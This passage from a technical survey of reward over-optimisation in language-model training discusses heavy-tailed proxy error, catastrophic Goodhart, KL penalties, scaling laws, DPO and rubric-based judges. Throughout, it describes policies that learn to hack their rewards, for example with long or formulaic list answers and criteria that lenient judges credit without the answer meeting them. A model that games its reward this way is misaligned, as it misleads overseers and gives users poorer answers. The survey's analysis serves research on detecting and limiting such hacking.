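Even when the proxy's error is independent of quality, gold reward can peak and then fall if the error is occasionally very large. Suppose one response in 10,000 triggers a scoring bug that adds 100 points regardless of quality, and the proxy is otherwise exact. The expected gold score is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean under best-of-1,000, 1.6 under best-of-10,000, and 0.9 under best-of-30,000. It falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that triggers the bug, and such a response is selected even if its quality is ordinary.

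A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. They call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

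*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail to limit gains in proxy reward when that reward is heavy-tailed. For a fixed c, the construction moves a probability of c/t onto responses that score above a very high threshold t, which raises the average proxy reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more common those responses have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

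For example, suppose the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. A policy that scores above one million once in 100,000 responses raises its average proxy reward by 15, or about 17 standard deviations, with a KL divergence below 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, raising the average by as many standard deviations would require at least 150 nats.

The gold reward hardly changes, because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while gold reward is light-tailed, some policies have unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no more gold reward than the reference policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. A stronger KL penalty does not exclude these policies, since their KL divergence can be arbitrarily small. However, the theorem proves only that such policies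 exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might instead lead to policies with both high proxy reward and high gold reward.

They also prove that if gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case is realistic. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the tail of Starling's scores was harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise average reward by less than 0.03, so this exploit was far too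 improbable and too poorly rewarded to defeat a KL penalty. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse exploits.

A bounded reward, such as the share of unit tests passed, cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but it can still be hacked, as the invented coding task in the previous section shows. Bounding a reward can also introduce an error if the true stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

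### Errors that depend on quality

Because the open reward models they tested appear light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation in earlier experiments came from dependence between error and quality. They also warn that obvious substitutes for independence fail, including requiring errors to average zero at every level of quality.

An example shows how badly that requirement can fail. Gold scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for every response with a gold score above −1. For worse responses, the proxy equals the gold score plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. If selection keeps only responses with a proxy score above 2, their average gold score is about 1.5. With a threshold of 3 it falls to 0.5, and with a threshold of 4 it is −1.0, below the starting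 average of 0. Excellent responses are so rare that most of the very high proxy scores belong to bad responses with large errors.

A reward model can fail in a similar way when it scores answers outside the range of its training data. It may score ordinary answers accurately but make large errors on strange ones, which are also more likely to be bad. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their gold scores to this extremal mechanism. They saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

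Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give another reason why gold reward can fall. In their model, people care about several features that compete for a limited resource, and the proxy omits at least one of them. Suppose a language model divides a fixed amount of effort between a response's accuracy a and polish b, with a + b = 1, and the gold reward is log a + log b. The proxy measures only b. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 increases gold reward from −1.83 to −1.39. Raising it further to 0.99 reduces gold reward to −4.62, because the added polish, though still valuable, is worth less than the lost accuracy. Gold reward falls without limit as b approaches 1.

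Competition of this kind is plausible where response length or reasoning is limited. The omission is less realistic, because a reward model scores the whole response and usually gives some weight to accuracy, even if too little. The loss is unlimited partly because of the logarithm. If the quality scale had a lowest score, gold reward would fall no further than that score.

### The geometry of a falling gold curve

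The true reward can fall even without rare bugs or unfamiliar text. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) explain the decline by the shape of the set of possible policies. For a model answering one prompt, a policy is a list of response probabilities that are at least zero and sum to 1. These lists form a solid with flat faces, and average reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line through it. Optimisation follows the steepest route for the proxy until some probability reaches zero, then has to turn and continue along a face or an edge.

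With three responses, the solid is a triangle:

| | Proxy | Gold | Start | At the turn | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Flattering answer | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average proxy reward | | | 1.67 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Average gold reward | | | 1.67 | 2.4 | 2 |

At first, optimisation mainly removes nonsense, which raises both proxy and gold reward. Once gold reward peaks, optimisation can raise proxy reward further only by replacing sound answers with flattering ones, which lowers gold reward.

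The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Subtracting each reward's average over the three responses turns the proxy and gold rewards into vectors 38 degrees apart. Gold reward is certain to rise as long as this angle, plus the angle between the proxy vector and the policy's direction of travel, is below 90 degrees. Before the turn, the policy travels along the proxy vector, so the sum is 38 degrees. After the turn, it travels at 71 degrees to the proxy vector and the sum is 109 degrees, so the rule stops optimisation at the turn. Because the rule protects against every true reward within 38 degrees of the proxy, in other cases it can stop optimisation while gold reward is still rising.

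Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small simulated environments, not on language models. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and its training changes weights instead of moving probabilities in a straight line. Their stopping rule also requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, which developers could estimate only with gold labels. The order of events in the triangle is still plausible for language models, since training can first remove plain failures, leaving a choice between good answers and answers that only score well.

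### What training on the proxy loses

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare two policies trained with the same KL penalty strength β, one on the gold reward and the other on a proxy. Relative to the gold-trained policy, the proxy-trained one multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(Z/β), where Z is again the proxy's error. An error of 1 multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7 when β is 1, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Their formula for the lost gold reward can be rearranged as

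gold reward lost = −Cov(G, e^(Z/β)) / E[e^(Z/β)]

where both the covariance and the average are over the gold-trained policy's responses. The loss is large when the proxy overrates poor responses and β is small.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap that is proportional to the root-mean-square error when rewards are bounded. Their summary, that the gap grows with the size of the error and with weaker penalties, is accurate for this limit, but the exact formula shows that the size of the error alone does not determine the gap. If the error is independent of gold reward, the covariance is zero and the proxy-trained policy earns as much gold reward as the gold-trained one at the same β. The noise does increase KL divergence, however. In the earlier example with equal normal variances, the proxy-trained policy earns 29% less gold reward than a gold-trained policy with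 the same KL divergence. The gap at a given β can also be negative. A proxy equal to twice the gold reward has large errors, but training on it has the same effect as halving β, which raises gold reward.

Their analysis also lets developers forecast gold reward before training. The change in gold reward is a covariance under the reference policy, so developers can estimate it by sampling responses from that policy and scoring them with both rewards. In their experiments, the related estimate of proxy gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, although weak penalties required more. The forecast will miss any exploit that is absent from the sample, however strongly training would later favour it.

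All these results describe the exact optimum of the penalised objective, and trained models may be far from it. On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward for a given KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, so the formula describes best-of-n better than it describes reinforcement learning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging several reward models brings the gold reward closer to what training on the gold reward itself would achieve, provided that errors cancel across the models. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

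### Harmless and helpful errors

An analysis of the optimum ignores how training gets there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path taken by *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. During training,

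rate of change of a response's logit = its probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Because the update is proportional to a response's probability, a common mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre response has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre response's at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The mediocre response gains probability until the average reward is close to 0.8, and by then the best response is rarer than before and has only a small advantage. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

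A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1 would remove the trap, and the policy would move directly towards the best response. Such an error is *beneficial* because gold reward rises faster than it would under training on the gold reward itself. Other errors are *benign*. Misscoring a bad response usually does no harm if its proxy score stays below the policy's average, because training still makes the response less likely. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect for a limited time. In the theorem, the initial probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training continues, so a rare exploit may start to matter if training runs long enough.

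The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network. The main theorem also assumes that responses are unrelated to each other, whereas training a real language model on one answer changes the probabilities of similar answers. Shang and colleagues prove that similarity between the mediocre and best responses can remove the trap.

They therefore trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. In some cases, though, partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

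In another experiment, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks the better response higher. A modified test that did not count errors likely to be harmless was usually better at predicting which reward models would raise gold reward most. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither test can reliably replace measuring gold reward after training.

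### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when an extremely capable agent optimises a proxy for outcomes in the world. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless; for example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies still. The second is the value obtained when a capable agent maximises a reward function with no information about people's preferences. They assume the second value is much lower, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

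Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(v, u)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D(v, u) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities v and u, where v is the threshold and u is the average true reward from optimising the uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Dividing by p accounts for the need for contingency plans. Identifying one safe outcome helps little if the agent probably cannot reach it, so the proxy must specify many alternatives.

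With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two summaries supplies at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published would supply less than 3% of that. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a contingency plan for a coding agent might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, where an outcome is a full history of what the agent observes. This corresponds to a p of roughly one in a million to one in a billion.

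The result depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. This is false for language, which is why reward models are useful. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes so that those in the same group have the same reward, while rewards across groups are independent. The theorem then uses the probability of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that this probability can be just as small as before, but their argument assumes that outcomes in the same group are attainable in the same environments. If a broad group such as "the power grid runs much as before" is almost always attainable, the requirement falls to a few bits.

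The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy. Language models are usually deployed with frozen weights, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such models do not explicitly optimise an objective once deployed. They leave open the question of when a frozen model would behave as if it were optimising one. The theorem does not cover cases where designers keep correcting the proxy as they observe the agent's behaviour.

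Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy and penalty strength for which the agent does better than the uninformed policy. The proof does not give the right strength for a given proxy, so developers have to find it by measuring gold reward at several levels of optimisation.

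## Experiments that use a second model as the gold standard

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues treat the scores of a large reward model as the truth, so the gap between proxy and gold scores is exact apart from sampling error. Some 2026 studies of rubric-based training also check a proxy judge against a stronger model, but the stronger model can misjudge answers too, so a gap between the two scores is harder to interpret.

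### Replacing labellers with a reward model

The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human-written answers, produced pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as the preferred one. They made 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

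The labels contained no noise because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Any error in a proxy therefore came from its limited size or data, or from the way it was trained, not from disagreement among labellers.

Gold reward rose and then fell. Using d = √KL as the measure of distance from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold scores:

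best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α governs the early rise, and β governs the losses that build up later. Both depend on the proxy, and each method has its own α and β. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, so they describe the data but don't explain it.

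### Where gold reward peaks

The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β·d

Suppose, for illustration, that best-of-n has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about n = 147. The gain is 0.80 at the peak, falls to 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.53 at n = 60,000, and would reach zero at about n = 24 million. Someone who tried only values up to 1,000 would see little more than a plateau.

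The test at n = 60,000 deserves weight because Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores out to 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated from low to high KL, but they had not fixed its form before collecting the high-KL data.

The reinforcement learning formula is much more sensitive to its coefficients. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at about 16 nats with a gain of 1.0. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 55 nats with a gain of 1.5. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, while a single value of α fitted reinforcement learning against proxies of every size. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation before gold reward starts to fall, and a small error in estimating β can put the predicted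 peak far from the true one.

The proxy scores were harder to model. They grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicted them poorly at larger distances. So the formulas predict gold reward better than they predict the gap between proxy and gold reward.

### What moves the peak

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this and that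 it may be specific to their set-up.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. The experiments tested only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail once policies can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

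Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but left its gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping an unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty can still be useful when nobody stops a run early, because an unpenalised run can end far below the reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues' language model did.

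KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n because reinforcement learning produces much more of it. Each update starts from the result of the last one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. At 10 nats, a policy trained with reinforcement learning may still be improving when best-of-n is well past its peak. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a larger proxy–gold gap and reached a higher gold score.

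The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what developers gain by retraining the reward model as they go. Suppose they cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows without limit as the rounds become shorter, which cannot be right. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it predicts an implausibly steep rise at the start of every round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail at very small distances and left open how many rounds are useful.

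### What a synthetic truth leaves out

One riddle from the experiments shows how the gold model's scores can differ from the truth. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. This drop in gold score is over-optimisation on a single question, although the trend is clean only when averaged over many questions. With best-of-30,000, the proxy selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

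If the gold model wrongly prefers an answer, the experiment still counts that answer as better. The design measures how badly a policy does when its proxy imitates the gold model imperfectly, but not how badly the gold model imitates people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may be correlated with one another, in which case results from the synthetic setting might not transfer. Their proxies and gold model shared an architecture, and a similar network may be easier for a proxy to copy than a person. If so, the synthetic curves understate how badly a policy does when its proxy imitates people.

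The limitation matters most when researchers use the design to rank remedies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared their training method with several others by how often a gold reward model preferred the resulting answers. A method can do well in this comparison because it resists errors in the proxy, which is what the researchers want to know, but the comparison cannot penalise answers that the gold model overrates.

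### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar algorithms train without a separate reward model, but a reward is implicit in the policy. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β (not the fitted coefficient above) gives

r(y) = β·log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for each prompt

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. Fitting the policy to people's choices therefore also fits a reward model whose scores are these log-ratios.

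Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such policies also over-optimise. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Besides DPO, they used IPO, which pulls the difference between the two implicit scores towards a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops pushing the scores apart once they reach the margin. They ran each method with seven values of β, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting model. The gold score was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

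With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With loose KL limits, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of the training data, so a policy can start to over-optimise before it has seen any example twice. IPO over-optimised the least.

In these experiments with direct methods, policy size made a large difference. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation. This may be consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a better proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that better proxies withstand more optimisation.

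Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to their win rates and found that it had half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d = √KL, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Their data therefore support using √KL as the horizontal scale, but do not show that the logarithmic formula is better than the best-of-n one. Neither formula can hold at every KL, because both eventually predict win rates below zero.

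Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate, though both are usual checks on a reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation either, even though smaller models relied heavily on length. A developer using these methods therefore needs an outside score to detect over-optimisation. In this experiment GPT-4 provided that score, so some of the fall in win rate could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgements and those of the people who labelled the training data.

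### How much gold reward a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a rule from a simplified model, then tests it with a larger gold model.

In the simplified model, the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy. To see how much gold reward it can gain, take any function f of the response and consider the distribution proportional to π₀·e^f. The KL divergence of π from this distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

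average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

Now let f be t·(R − μ), where R is the gold score of a response and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). If Δ is the policy's average gain in gold reward, then

t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

Δ ≤ σ·√(2K)

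This argument doesn't involve a proxy, so the limit applies even to a policy trained on the gold reward itself. The argument explains why gold reward can at first rise no faster than in proportion to √KL. Best-of-n comes close to the limit when the proxy is perfect. At n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations and the expected best draw is 3.24. The limit also confirms that the formula for reinforcement learning must fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

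Data impose a separate limit. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses. In the simplified model it contains no information about any other response, whose expected gold score therefore stays at μ. If a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, then on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for an answer. Even a policy that knew their exact scores could do no better than pick the highest. The best of N independent draws grows very slowly with N, because e^(t·maximum) is never more than the sum of e^(t·score) over the draws. Taking averages, then logarithms, and choosing t as before gives

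Δ ≤ σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

With p = 0.01, for instance, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises this ceiling only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

Both limits apply, so the smaller one is binding. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons then justifies another 0.69 nats, which for best-of-n amounts to doubling n. They also prove that taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which yields a complete ranking, comes within a constant factor of the ceiling.

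The theorem predicts that gold reward will plateau but not decline. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold score given the data. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers gold reward on average, because its scores already account for what the data leave uncertain. The falling curves in experiments must therefore come from proxies that score unfamiliar responses higher than the data justify. The recommended budget marks the point where further optimisation stops raising gold reward, but the point where it starts to do harm depends on how the proxy errs.

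Aouad and colleagues used an open reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then found the largest gain in gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

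For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M only 57.1%, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. Support for the exact form is much weaker, since a line in log M explained 99.0%. Over this range of M, the √(log M) and log M curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when scaled to agree at both ends. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With realistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

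The good fit is surprising because the experiment resembles the theory so little. Gold scores were skewed rather than normal for the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined. The test prompts were also new, so almost none of the candidate answers had appeared in a comparison, and the theory taken literally would predict no gain. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, which the theory represents only through the fraction p. Aouad and colleagues also added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

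Their results also cast doubt on how general the 2,000-comparison threshold is. Their smallest datasets lie below it, and a sharp jump there would have made the fit poor. Newer base models may learn from fewer examples. Finally, each peak is at the best n according to the gold model, so a developer without gold scores would not know where to stop and might gain less.

### Stronger judges that do not define the truth

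When a proxy judge grades responses against a rubric, researchers can compare its verdicts with those of a stronger judge, one criterion at a time. The stronger judge serves as the gold standard, but the proxy was not trained on its labels, and the stronger judge's verdicts can be wrong.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the training reward climbed steeply, while the reward from the three frontier models rose much less and levelled off. The two rewards stayed close when GPT-OSS-120B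 was the judge.

To separate exploitation from improvement, they looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit since the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

This is a share of rubric credit, unlike the exploit rate, which is a share of attempts. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

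The exploitation rate can rise when progress slows, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. For example, if the judge wrongly credits 40 criteria at every checkpoint and genuine new successes fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The rate should therefore be read alongside the panel's reward and the number of wrong credits. In these runs, the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

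Most of the errors came from lenient reading. Among 53,447 criteria that a training judge credited and the panel rejected, 36% asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Training seems to have increased the number of these errors, but the proportions hardly changed and were nearly the same for both judges.

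In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 20 times the price, as the gold judge. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

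They also report *overclaim*, the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. *Underclaim* is the reverse. If every criterion counts equally,

proxy–gold gap = overclaim − underclaim

At step 600 of the medical run, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The proxy judge accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected in 41.5% of cases (overclaim), and the reverse happened in 2.5% (underclaim). Comparing average scores could not have shown that almost all the errors were overclaims.

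The gap can mislead when used to compare training methods. Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy cannot count on any one criterion. They compared this with the full rubric and with a scheme that gives more weight to criteria on which a prompt's sampled responses differ. The figures below are averages over steps 400 to 600 of the medical runs:

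| Reward during training | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| About 40% of criteria left out | 28.5 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| About 50% of criteria left out | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Criteria reweighted | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.2 |

Reweighting had a slightly smaller gap than the full rubric but a worse gold score and more overclaim. Leaving out 40% widened the gap but slightly improved both the gold score and overclaim. A gap can shrink because the proxy score has dropped, without any gain in quality, so studies have to report the gold score alongside it. The gap and overclaim can also change in opposite directions, presumably because the scores weight the criteria, while overclaim counts each criterion once.

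The differences in the table are small for single training runs. Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout method twice in one setting, with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and got gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, a spread as large as the largest difference in the table. The science results for the 8-billion-parameter policy are more convincing, since leaving out half the criteria raised the gold score from 50.4 to 57.4 and cut the gap from 37.2 to 29.5.

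### Whether a fixed bias can make the curves diverge

Yang and colleagues treat the divergence of the two curves as their sign of hacking and do not interpret the size of the gap. They reason that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it "can neither create nor remove" the divergence. This is correct if the bias changes every response's score by the same amount, as when a judge always takes off ten points.

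Judges are rarely biased in that way. More often a judge favours or dislikes some feature of a response. Its rule can stay fixed while its effect on the average changes, because training changes how common the feature is. Suppose the proxy judge adds 0.2 to any answer laid out as a list with headings, the gold judge subtracts 0.2 from it, and training makes such answers common:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
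|---|---|---|
| Share of answers laid out as lists | 10% | 90% |
| True quality | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Proxy score | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Gold score | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The proxy curve rises and the gold curve falls, as in reward hacking, but the answers have improved. Both judges' scoring rules stay the same. Even if the proxy judge had no bias and measured quality perfectly, its score would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 while the gold score fell.

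A fixed rule can also hide a decline in true quality. Suppose both judges add 0.2 to the score of any answer that contains a list. If the share of answers with lists rises from 10% to 90% while average true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.40, both judges' average scores rise from 0.52 to 0.58, and the gap between them stays at zero.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions hold under a constant bias but not under one that depends on the distribution of responses, and they offer other evidence that quality really fell. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer reached the length limit. The runs differed most clearly on criteria that called for substance. At step 600, the gold judge marked 41.9% of the criteria asking for a comparison as met for the policy trained on the full rubric,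 against 55.9% for the policy trained with half the criteria left out. For criteria asking for an example, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%.

This makes it much more likely that the answers got worse than that the gold judge was just biased against lists. The size of the decline is still uncertain, because the 22-point fall could reflect both worse answers and harsher scoring by the gold judge as the answers became more formulaic. People could separate the two effects by grading a sample of early and late answers.

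### Errors that proxy and gold share

The gap between proxy and gold scores cannot reveal errors that both scorers make, and a stronger gold model may still make the same errors. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may come from shared training data as well as from good judgment.

In the panel study, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, and the judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The two measures are not directly comparable, and they come from different responses. Human experts also disagree with one another about as often as the judges disagree with them. Still, the figures are what one would expect if the three judges shared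 some errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out.

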